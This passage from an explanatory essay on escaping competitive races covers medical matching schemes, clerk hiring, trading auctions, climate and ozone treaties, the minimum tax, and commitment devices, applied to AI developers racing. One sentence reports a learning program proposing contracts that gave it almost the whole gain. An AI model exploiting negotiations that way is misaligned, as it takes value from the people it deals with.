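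Several British clearinghouses instead multiplied the two rankings and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. In the example, South and Cara rank each other first, so their product is 1 and they match. North is Ben's first choice and he is its third, so their product is 3, the same as West and Ann's. North and Ann rank each other second, which gives 4, so North is matched with Ben and Ann with West, although North and Ann would both prefer each other. They could have prevented this by agreeing beforehand to list each other first. As more pairs do that, anyone who submits an honest list gets whoever remains.

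Different British regions adopted different clearinghouses for the same kind of hospital job, and Roth obtained exact descriptions of seven.

| Scheme | Method | Stable? | Outcome by 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edinburgh (from 1969), Cardiff | Deferred acceptance | Yes, with rare exceptions | In use |
| Newcastle, Birmingham, Edinburgh (from 1967) | Priority based on the two rankings | No | Abandoned |
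| London Hospital, Cambridge | Highest total score for all pairs | No | In use |

Shortly before Newcastle dropped its scheme in 1981, up to 80 per cent of students and senior doctors were listing only one name, a sign that they had already made a deal. The dean blamed a surplus of posts for making doctors in outlying hospitals anxious to fill theirs early. But Cardiff regularly had more posts than graduates too, and its scheme lasted. The two unstable schemes that survived each served a single medical school, where turning down an assigned post was frowned on. With only seven schemes to compare, other local differences could still explain part of the pattern.

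Kagel and Roth removed many of those differences in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (2000). Groups of twelve people played six firms and six workers in a small job market. A match with a highly productive partner paid about $15, and a match with a less productive one paid about $5. Pairs could form in any of three periods, but matching cost each person $2 in the first period and $1 in the second. Firms could make only one offer per period, so waiting was risky and people matched too early. Kagel and Roth then added a clearinghouse in the final period, which used either deferred acceptance or Newcastle's method.

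Early deals persisted under Newcastle's method, but people gradually moved to later matches under deferred acceptance. At first many participants tried to match early, and some reached the clearinghouse only because they had failed. Those who used deferred acceptance, the stable method, learned that it was safe to wait. This supports the view that the method mattered in Britain, though the result depended on a mismatch being much worse for participants than matching early.

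Stability does not guarantee that a clearinghouse will keep its participants. Married American doctors began leaving the match in the 1970s because it handled couples badly. Kagel and Roth mention that law firms in Vancouver and the dental specialty of periodontics abandoned stable clearinghouses in the 1990s.

### Why judges keep breaking their hiring dates

Federal judges in the United States hire recent law graduates as clerks, and have repeatedly tried to stop racing each other for them by agreeing on dates. One policy set 1 February as the earliest date for receiving applications and 1 March for interviews. *The Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Avery, Jolls and colleagues, 2001) records that the judges' national policy body abandoned it in September 1998 after widespread violations, and that hiring then moved even earlier.

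Judges had often hired law clerks at the start of a student's second year, about two years before the job began, according to *The New Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Avery, Jolls and colleagues, 2007). A new plan urged them to wait until the autumn of the third year, but it failed too. The legal news site Above the Law reported that the courts had separated their online application system from the plan and that some appeals judges were already advertising posts for 2015. An announcement on NALP's *Judicial Clerkship Info for Career Services* page later described the plan as "effectively discontinued".

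The courts tried again with a pilot plan that postponed hiring until after the second year for students who entered law school in 2017 or later. Judges and law school deans gave it good reviews, and in June 2025 the courts still timed the release of applications to fit it. But the legal commentator Lat, writing about the 2026 round, said that only some judges follow it, mostly liberals or Democratic appointees. He also described a "mad scramble" among those judges, because applications arrived at noon on a Monday and interviews could start at noon on Tuesday. American hospitals had the same trouble in the 1940s.

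A common date relies on each judge to hold back, because it leaves the reward for going early in place. A judge who interviews a week early gets first pick of the candidates. Federal judges hold office for life, and nobody fines them for interviewing early.

### Taking the value out of a millisecond

Stock exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trader is offering shares at $10.00 when news makes them worth $10.05. The seller races to cancel the offer before other traders can buy at the old price. Being a few millionths of a second slower means losing the 5 cents a share, so trading firms spend heavily on faster cables, radio links and computers.

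*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. If several traders see the same news, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $10.05. A speed advantage of a ten-thousandth of a second would matter only if the news arrived in the last thousandth of the interval.

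The speed race was still going at the time of the proposal. Budish and his co-authors studied brief price gaps between a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks it. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one barely changed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders, so they could see who had lost each race. Races happened about once a minute in a typical large share and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The researchers estimated that the races cost investors in shares around $5 billion a year worldwide.

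These figures measure the race but not how well the remedy works. Cboe, an exchange operator, runs periodic auctions in Europe alongside continuous trading, so the race in the main market continues. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its auctions, held every few seconds, with continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges hesitate to switch to auctions partly because they sell fast connections and data feeds, which would be worth less without the race.

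### Two proposals for AI

A windfall clause would shrink the prize for winning an AI race. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggested that AI developers promise to give away part of any enormous future profits, for instance those above 1 per cent of world output. Developers give up little by signing while such profits seem unlikely. In the five-firm race with a prize of 10, giving half the prize to outsiders would cut a lone racer's gain from 10.5 to 6.5. Even giving away all of it would leave the usual gain of 2.5 from racing.

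The proposal assumes that a court could make an immensely rich company keep an old promise, and that the competitors want money. A government seeking military advantage would still get most of what it wanted. Nobody has been able to test whether such a promise would hold, because no company has ever made a yearly profit equal to one per cent of world output, which is more than $1 trillion.

Kapelko (2026) objects in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that windfall clauses need somebody with the power to compel firms, and proposes a voluntary scheme that funds itself. It builds on a model by Tan (2025) in which one firm deploys its AI first and a follower gets a smaller share of the value. Suppose that deploying first costs 1, the leader gets three quarters of the value and the follower a quarter, and the AI works safely with probability 0.8. If it doesn't, each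 firm loses 10. When the AI is worth 4, the leader can expect to lose 0.6 and the follower 1.2, so each firm would rather lead. In this example, firms rush to deploy once the value passes 2.5, although leading is profitable only above 5. Tan calls the range in between the "Suicide Region". It disappears if safety research raises the probability of safety to 0.95.

Kapelko's matchmaker would raise money for that research by charging labs a fee to arrange deals in which they share computing power, data or discoveries that don't put them in direct conflict. The fee would be a Pigouvian tax, equal to the expected harm from the faster progress each deal causes. Labs would pay because arranging such deals themselves costs more, and they would not bypass the matchmaker because it could exclude them from later deals.

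Kapelko proves that the fund eventually closes the Suicide Region under the model's assumptions, though not necessarily before somebody deploys. The money must also buy safety without making AI much more capable. If too much of it leaks into capabilities, arranging more deals doesn't help. In a stricter version of the model, any leakage makes a very large number of deals counterproductive.

The paper presents a formal model and reports no trial. It attributes the rarity of deals between labs to the cost of arranging them, but rivals may not want to strengthen each other, in which case a cheaper broker won't bring them together. Another problem is that the fee rises with the size of the possible disaster. If the disaster is bad enough, the correct fee exceeds what a deal is worth to the labs, so they would make no deals and the fund would stay empty.

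### What the successful rules needed

Catch shares and the lasting clearinghouses relied on an authority that could set one rule for nearly everyone in the race. Compulsion was neither sufficient nor necessary, since Newcastle's compulsory scheme failed and the voluntary American match lasted. But gaps in coverage did harm. Roth notes that by 1987 some British health districts outside the early matching schemes were advertising posts even earlier to pre-empt them, sometimes 18 months ahead. AI developers in different countries have no common authority, so a rule that covers only some of them may run into the same problem.

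The authority also needs something it can measure. A regulator can weigh a catch, and a clearinghouse can count posts and read ranked lists. Kapelko's matchmaker would have to estimate the cost of a disaster and how much each research grant speeds up AI. Kapelko concedes that there is no standard measure of that cost.

Most participants must also gain, especially those who could block the change. Regulators have often given the first catch shares to boats already in the fishery, which wins their support at the expense of newcomers. Exchanges have less reason to support batch auctions, because they would lose income while investors got most of the benefit. An AI firm that expects to win has a similar reason to refuse a windfall clause, because it would lose the most by sharing profits.

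## Getting enough parties to join

Without a common authority, each country or firm can refuse to join an agreement, so the agreement has to make joining worth more than staying out. This is difficult for the five firms, because members benefit from a coalition only once four firms have joined, and the firm that stays out then earns the most.

### Why coalitions stay small

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no third party can enforce. Barrett noted that nobody can force a country to join such a treaty and that members can withdraw. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving or breaking it.

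Given the five firms' figures, a coalition that always does what is best for its members as a group would race if it had three members but show restraint if it had four.

A coalition of four firms is stable. Each member gets 0.5. If one leaves, the other three would get −0.5 each by carrying on, so they give up and everybody gets 0, including the firm that left. The fifth firm has no reason to join, since it gets 4 outside and would get 1.5 as a member.

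A coalition of five is not stable. If one firm leaves, the other four still do better by restraining than by racing, so they keep restraining, and the firm that left gets 4 instead of 1.5.

Four restrainers produce a total payoff of 6, not far below the maximum of 7.5. But the stable coalition doesn't grow with the number of parties, so it would still be four if there were 100 firms with the same costs and benefits. Those four would produce a total payoff of 386, which is 4 per cent of the 9,650 that full restraint would produce. In Barrett's own, more elaborate models, self-enforcing treaties also achieve little when many countries share a resource.

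Coalitions can be larger when there is less to gain. If restraint cost 4.5 instead of 3.5, a coalition would be worthwhile only if all five firms joined. All five would stay, but their total gain would be only 2.5. If restraint cost 1.5, two firms would form a stable coalition and the other three would free-ride, for a total gain of 7 out of a possible 17.5. A treaty may therefore have many signatories only because it changes little.

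### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A participation threshold is the number or share of parties that must join before an agreement takes effect. If the five firms set it at four, they still have to decide which one stays out, and each wants to be the one that does. A threshold of five removes this problem, because a firm that refuses gets 0 instead of 1.5.

The threshold is weak because, after one firm refuses, the other four could sign a new pact and get 0.5 each instead of nothing. A firm that expects this will refuse and collect 4. The threshold brings in all five firms only if the other four would abandon an agreement that still benefits them, so they need some way to commit to that in advance.

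An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make the same pledge. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrated it with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. If everyone helps to build it, each resident gains 900. A resident who stays at home while the others build gains 950, and one who works on a dike that is never finished loses 100. People may stay at home because they fear that nobody else will come, or because they expect the others to do the work. The mayor can deal with the first problem by starting work only if enough people turn up, and with both by requiring everyone to turn up. But a resident who thinks that even one neighbour will refuse then has no reason to turn up, and if everyone thinks this, the dike isn't built and the town floods.

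Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, adds a bonus. A sponsor promises to pay everyone who pledged if the contract fails for lack of pledges. For the five firms, let the threshold be five and the bonus 0.2:

| Other firms pledging | Payoff if the firm pledges | Payoff if the firm refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Pledging is now each firm's best choice, whatever it expects the others to do. So all five pledge, the contract takes effect, and the sponsor pays nothing. If one firm refused by mistake, the sponsor would owe the other four 0.8 in total.

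This works only if the contract requires every firm to pledge. With a threshold of four, a firm that expects the other four to pledge would rather refuse and get 4. The bonus also doesn't stop four firms from making a second pact after the first one fails, which would again make refusal worth 4. Firms may also differ in their prospects, and a single firm that expects to win the race could make the whole contract fail by refusing. Tabarrok also analysed groups whose members value the project differently and keep their values private. In one example, with a large group and values spread evenly from zero upwards, the sponsor's most profitable terms lead to success only half the time, even though the project costs nothing to produce.

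*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants offered money for a shared project, and if the offers fell short, they got their money back plus a bonus proportional to what they had offered. The experiment varied the size of the bonus, the size of the group and what participants knew. Cason and Zubrickas reported that participants responded to the bonuses as the theory predicts, but with systematic deviations. These deviations fit a model in which people make mistakes more often when the mistakes lose them less money.

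A later experiment came closer to real crowdfunding. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put 280 students into groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned how much the project's success would be worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, and everyone could see the pledges as they came in.

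| Bonus if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall when they failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses worked better than no bonus, but the difference between the two bonuses could easily be chance (p = 0.12). When the bonus covered all pledges, many students waited for one another until the last few seconds, and some projects narrowly missed the target. The early bonus reduced this problem and cost the sponsor less. A third of the projects still failed, although each cost 300 and was worth at least 469 to the group.

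Cooperating was also easier in the experiment than in a race between firms. Nobody profited from a project's failure, and nobody could break a pledge because the computer collected them all.

Crowdfunding sites commonly use plain assurance contracts. Bonuses have been used much less outside the laboratory, and Cason and colleagues suggest that fundraisers may be reluctant to risk their own money on them. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020), in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, included a pilot field experiment on raising money to pay farmers who manage their land in ways that help the environment. Tabarrok's claim in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses work still relied on laboratory experiments. In his latest experiment, announced in Marginal Revolution's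 *Breaking Ground* (2026), bonuses also helped when a buyer needed all the owners' assets together and owners could hold out, like the fish farmer who wants payment for his signature.

### Penalties for staying out

A penalty of more than 2.5 deters a firm from racing. It would also be enough to get the fifth firm to join a coalition of four, and then to keep any of the five from leaving.

A small coalition may be unable to hurt anyone that much. Suppose each member can take 1 from each outsider, for example by refusing to trade with it, without losing anything itself. Two members can impose a penalty of 2, which isn't enough to make a third firm join. Three can impose 3, which makes the remaining two better off joining. So everybody joining and nobody joining are both equilibria, and the hard part is getting the first three to join, since each receives −0.5 until a fourth does.

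William Nordhaus applied this idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, without a tariff, the only stable coalitions were ones that cut emissions very little. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most regions, but at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff left many outside. More ambitious clubs need heavier penalties because their members give up more. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which is doubtful when one of them is the United States.

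The European Union's carbon border charge is a milder measure. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertilizer have owed a charge for the carbon released in making them, minus any carbon price the producer has paid abroad. The deduction gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves, because otherwise Europe gets the money. But the charge covers only a few industries and will not reach its full level until 2034. Importers can't start paying the 2026 charge until February 2027, so the first year has been more a test of the paperwork than of the incentive. Several large exporting countries, including China, India and Russia, object to the charge as a trade barrier.

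### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have used trade limits on countries outside a treaty most successfully to protect the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Barrett (1999) listed ozone protection as an international problem that basically resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Every country benefits when others stop making CFCs, but a country that keeps making them can take over the others' customers.

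In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect in January 1989. Industrial countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996.

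The members also agreed not to trade CFCs with non-members or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. They considered extending the ban to goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, though they never did. Each new member made staying out more costly, because non-members lost another supplier and another market.

Poorer countries had ten extra years to make their cuts, but China and India still stayed out. Both expected to build many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls, and scientists who assessed the ozone layer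 for the United Nations in 2022 expected it to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

Researchers disagree about why so many countries joined. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gave much of the credit to the trade limits, which made joining the best choice once enough others had joined. Members hardly ever had to use the limits, which could mean that the threat worked or that countries joined for other reasons. The timing of China's and India's decisions suggests that the fund mattered more to them, though by then the trade limits were starting to affect them as well.

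Substitutes for CFCs made it cheaper for countries to comply with the Montreal Protocol. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stood to profit from selling replacements and came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The treaty itself seems to have caused much of the innovation that later made compliance cheap. The economist Eugenie Dugoua found that patents and scientific papers on substitutes increased sharply after countries had signed, compared with work on similar chemicals. Her finding is evidence against some accounts, which conclude that the treaty succeeded because the technology was ready.

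The United States also had a strong reason to act alone. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official American estimates that cutting CFCs without any other country would bring the United States benefits of about $1.4 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. In the five-firm example, the equivalent would be a firm that gained more than 3.5 from its own restraint and so had no reason to race. Such a country can start a coalition without waiting for others. The trade limits and the fund probably mattered more for countries that had less to gain, although we can't tell from a single treaty how much each contributed.

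### Why Kyoto did worse

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The treaty set no limits for developing countries. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrial countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

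The United States, with 36 per cent, rejected the treaty in 2001. Russia had 17 per cent, and without both countries the rest could reach only 47 per cent, so the threshold gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. It could meet its generous limit without cutting emissions, because its industry had collapsed after 1990. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

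Stricter limits would not have solved this. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and that trade restrictions strong enough to do so might lack credibility and legitimacy. Nearly all goods take energy to make, so members who cut off trade with a large outsider would also hurt themselves. Barrett recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Governments took a step in this direction in 2016 by adding hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, to the Montreal Protocol.

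### Known dangers and common commitments

Participation also depends on how clearly the parties can see the danger. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), had groups of ten people contribute to a common pool after discussing targets and making pledges. If the pool was too small, everyone suffered a large loss. Most groups avoided the loss when players knew that they needed 150 units. When they knew only that the required amount lay between 100 and 200, contributions collapsed and groups fell far short.

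The difference comes from how much one more unit helps. When a group has contributed 149 units and knows it needs 150, one more unit prevents the whole loss. If the required amount is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units, one more unit lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That reduction may be worth the cost to the group but not to the person who pays. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that narrowing the range helped only once little uncertainty remained. AI developers who don't know how fast is too fast are in a similar position to the players with the wide range, so evidence that only narrows their estimates of the danger may not get them to cooperate.

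Changing what the parties negotiate about can also help. If each of the five firms pledges only its own level of restraint, its best pledge is none. If each firm instead proposes a level for all five, and the lowest proposal binds everyone, each does best by proposing full restraint. The 3.5 it gives up now brings it 5 instead of 1, and a lower proposal would reduce its rivals' restraint as well as its own.

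Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels tested this approach in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (2021). Participants with different costs and benefits negotiated contributions to a public good and were free to stay out. They cooperated more when they negotiated one commitment that applied equally to everyone than when each made an individual promise, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. The uniform commitment also did better than a package tailored to each party, which is closer to what governments attempted at Kyoto. This was true whether or not the experimenters enforced the agreements, but enforcement helped the uniform commitment most. The parties still have to find a number that means much the same for all of them. A minimum carbon price may qualify, but AI developers would have to agree on what to count.

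### The minimum tax and its American exception

Countries have long competed for multinational companies by lowering taxes on their profits. The global minimum tax, negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets a floor of 15 per cent for large multinationals, and it works even against countries that don't join.

Under the 15 per cent global minimum tax, a company that earns 100 in a country taxing it at 5 per cent owes another 10. (The actual calculation leaves out some income linked to payroll and physical assets.) GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) sets out who may collect it. The low-tax country can collect the 10 itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, the undertaxed profits rule lets other participating countries where the group operates collect it. A tax haven that stays out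 therefore gives up revenue without saving the company anything. The penalty also earns money for the countries that impose it, whereas a trade ban hurts them, so the threat is much more credible. More than 60 countries had introduced the tax by August 2026.

But the backstop also applied to American companies, and the United States objected. In June 2025 the G7 group of large economies agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from both the home-country rule and the backstop, because they judged that American law already taxes those groups' profits adequately (Mayer Brown, 2026). The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted the arrangement in January 2026. It is open to any country whose tax system qualifies, though only the United States qualified at the time (RSM, 2026).

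American companies still have to pay the domestic top-up taxes of the countries where they operate. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026), other countries got a renewed commitment to those taxes as part of the deal. But if a tax haven doesn't charge one, no other country can use the home-country rule or the backstop to collect the difference from an American group. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, judged the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax. The OECD is still developing the system, and in September 2026 it published rules for countries to review one another's tax laws (Mondaq, *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance*, 2026).

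### When the penalties fall on those who join

The talks on shipping emissions went worse because of threats from the United States. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, approved draft rules that would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above a limit. The United States then threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, and in October governments accepted a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

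Threats of this kind can be smaller than the penalties that hold a coalition together. If a pact needs all five firms, each gains 1.5 by signing. An outsider who can take more than 1.5 from any firm that signs can stop the pact, whereas a penalty must exceed 2.5 to bring a free rider into a coalition of four.

Governments met in London and put off the decision for a second time on 4 December 2026. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries supported the core design and a handful blocked progress. The opponents included the United States, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Panama and Liberia, according to an observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). Panama's and Liberia's opposition matters because they register a large share of the world's ships.

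The talks will continue with a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the new text replaces two sets of emissions targets with a single one that would split in two later, and leaves the new targets undecided. Companies that miss them could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into a common fund, and might earn a return. Governments could approve this version in April 2027 and adopt it in October, but it may not win enough votes either. Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

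German shipowners are among those who still want a global rule. They already face similar rules in the European Union and Britain, and they complain that competitors elsewhere don't.

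## Making a promise binding

Signing an agreement doesn't change what a firm would gain by breaking it. Suppose all five firms sincerely promise restraint. When the time comes to act, a firm that expects its rivals to keep their word gets 1.5 by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it. By then new managers may have taken over, investors may be pressing for results, or a rumour may have convinced everyone that a rival is about to cheat. The rivals can foresee this, so they have little reason to rely on the promise, even if the firm would have kept it.

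A commitment device is an arrangement by which a party makes breaking its own future promise costly or impossible.

### Why it can help to have fewer options

Thomas Schelling set out the theory of binding promises in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He pointed out that a company's right to be sued, which textbooks list alongside its right to sue, gives it the power to make promises. For example, nobody would lend a company money if they couldn't take it to court.

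In another of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises silence, and may mean it, but both know he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess a shameful secret, or commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, to give the kidnapper something to reveal if the victim talked.

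Schelling also noted that a threat is a burden to whoever made it when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden when it succeeds. Once a firm's promise has persuaded its rivals to hold back, the firm already has what it wanted, and keeping the promise only adds expense.

Binding oneself alone is no use in the five-firm game. If one firm makes it impossible for itself to race, each of its rivals still gains 2.5 by racing, and the firm is stuck with −2.5. The commitment has to depend on what the others do. Devices differ in how easily they allow this:

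| Device | Familiar example | What a firm would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forfeited deposit | A tenant's deposit | Hand over money that it gets back only if it restrains itself |
| Delegation to a third party | An escrow agent in a house sale | Let someone else make the choice |
| Contract with side payments | Damages for late building work | Promise to pay its rivals if it races |
| Irreversible investment | An army that burns the bridge behind it | Get rid of what it would need in order to race |
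| Published conditional policy | A shop's promise to match any lower price | Announce that it will restrain itself as long as the others do |

Nobody has to enforce an irreversible investment, but whoever makes it first is exposed until the others follow. Schelling's remedy for such problems was to divide a bargain into small steps. If the firms each sell a tenth of their equipment at a time, the first to sell risks only about 0.25 instead of 2.5. A rival can still cheat on the last step, but it gains only a tenth as much. A bigger problem is that a firm can usually buy the equipment back.

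A published policy is the easiest promise to make but the least binding, because the managers who published it can withdraw it. AI companies, for example, have revised their conditional safety policies. A shop's promise to match competitors' prices is more binding because customers can hold the shop to it. Economists suspect that such promises keep prices high, because a rival that cuts its prices wins few customers. Methods that help competitors keep a useful promise can also help them collude against everyone else.

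### Deposits

In *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007, journal version 2009), Gerber and Wichardt proposed a scheme for parties that have no common authority. Each party first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral body. If all of them pay, each gets its deposit back once it has done its share, and loses it otherwise. If anyone fails to pay, the body returns every deposit and the parties are back in the original game.

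For the five firms, the deposit has to exceed 2.5, like any other penalty for racing. This assumes the body finds every breach. If it might miss some, the deposit would have to be larger.

A firm that pays the deposit gets 1.5 if the other four pay too. If any of them refuses, the firm gets its deposit back, and all five race and get 0. A firm that refuses gets 0 whatever the others do, so a firm never loses by paying. But if two firms refuse, neither gains by paying alone, so nobody paying is also an equilibrium.

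Charging for the service makes that bad outcome slightly harder to escape. If the neutral body keeps a fee of 0.1 whether or not the agreement goes ahead, a firm that pays loses 0.1 if the agreement fails, while success is worth 1.4. The firm should therefore pay if it thinks the chance that the other four will pay is more than about 7 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the assurance game.

The neutral body already holds the deposit, so it can penalise a breach by keeping the money, which Gerber and Wichardt consider far easier than collecting a fine afterwards. They suggested the World Bank as a possible holder. The agreement can also require a firm to prove that it restrained itself before it gets a refund. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, similarly argued that a penalty between states must be large enough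 to deter a breach, and that states must expect someone to impose it. A deposit can meet both conditions, although a powerful government might still put pressure on whoever holds it.

A firm also needs at least 6 in cash, with 2.5 for the deposit and 3.5 for the restraint itself. Gerber and Wichardt proposed dividing the task into stages and reusing the same deposit at each one. With five equal stages, a firm would need only a little over 0.5 for the deposit and 0.7 for each stage of restraint. Staging wouldn't help in a race with a prize of 10, where the deposit has to exceed 10.5 and a single breach may be enough to win.

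*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested deposits in the laboratory. When an agreement needed every player to join, the groups achieved nearly the best possible result. When it needed only some of them, deposits were far less effective and in some cases disruptive. A likely reason is that each player wants to be the one that stays out, as with the five firms when only four must join.

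An earlier experiment supports this. McEvoy (2008) let coalition members break their commitments and made them pay for enforcement. The group then produced less of the public good, partly because many members cheated and partly because it took more members to make a coalition worthwhile. (If enforcement cost each of the five firms 0.6, four members would get −0.1 each, so only a coalition of all five would be worthwhile.) The groups did significantly better when everyone had to join. In a laboratory, though, the experimenter can hold the money and see every contribution. Enforcement is harder outside it, where a government might refuse to hand over a large deposit and the holder might not dare to keep it.

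### Contracts with side payments

A contract can require a firm that breaks its promise to pay its rivals, who might get nothing from a forfeited deposit. Suppose a firm that races must pay 1 to each of the other four, the amount each loses when it races. A lone racer gets 4, pays out 4 and ends up with 0. Each of the others gets 0.5 from the game and 1 from the racer, so they are as well off as if it had kept its promise. They also have a good reason to look for breaches, and perhaps to invent them.

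The contract should take effect only when everyone has accepted it. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players in a prisoner's dilemma don't cooperate if each commits separately to paying the other.

Whoever drafts the contract may be able to take most of the gain. Full restraint is worth 7.5 to the five firms together. One firm could refuse to sign unless each of the others paid it 1.4, which would give it 7.1 and leave them 0.1 each. The others would still do better by agreeing than by racing. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which a learning program came to propose contracts that gave it almost the whole gain.

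### Letting someone else choose

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that will make a player's choice if the player wants it to. It publishes its plan in advance. For the five firms, the plan could be to choose restraint for all of them if all five delegate, and otherwise to race on behalf of those that did. A firm that delegates gets 1.5 if the other four do too. Otherwise it races, as it would have done anyway, so it loses nothing by delegating.

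The plan works only if the mediator will race even when four of the five firms have delegated. An assurance contract with a threshold of five was weak because those four could make a new pact without the fifth. A mediator with fixed instructions won't make that pact for them. The firms must also be unable to reverse their choices, since those four would want to.

A mediator needs much more control than a deposit holder, because it has to act for the firms as well as find out what they did. Navigation software can spread traffic over several roads for the drivers who follow it, but nobody can run five companies' research that way. A mediator might instead control something that all of them need, such as shared computers. An AI system might do some of the job, if the firms trusted the people who built it.

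### Programs that read one another

A published policy would bind a firm much more tightly if its rivals could read the exact rule it uses and be sure that it will follow it. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this case in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the text of the others before it chooses. All five firms could submit this one:

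```
read the programs of all five firms
if all five texts are identical:
    restrain
else:
    race
```

The programs' texts match, so every firm restrains itself and gets 1.5. If one firm submits a program that always races, the other four programs detect the difference and race too, and that firm gets 0. No firm gains by changing its program, so full restraint is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once, with no deposit or mediator.

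This design is fragile because the program compares texts rather than behaviour. If one firm adds a comment or a stray space, its program still works the same way, but the texts no longer match and all five firms race. Firms that wrote their programs separately would almost certainly fail to cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) gives a more tolerant design for two players, in which a program simulates what its rival would do against it and then does the same. Two such programs could simulate each other for ever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without running the simulation, which eventually ends the chain.

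With any design, it is still an equilibrium for everybody to submit a program that always races, and a player still has to prove that the program it shows is the one that will act. The nearest thing companies and governments have to source code is a policy document, which managers or ministers interpret as they go along.

### What language models did with these devices

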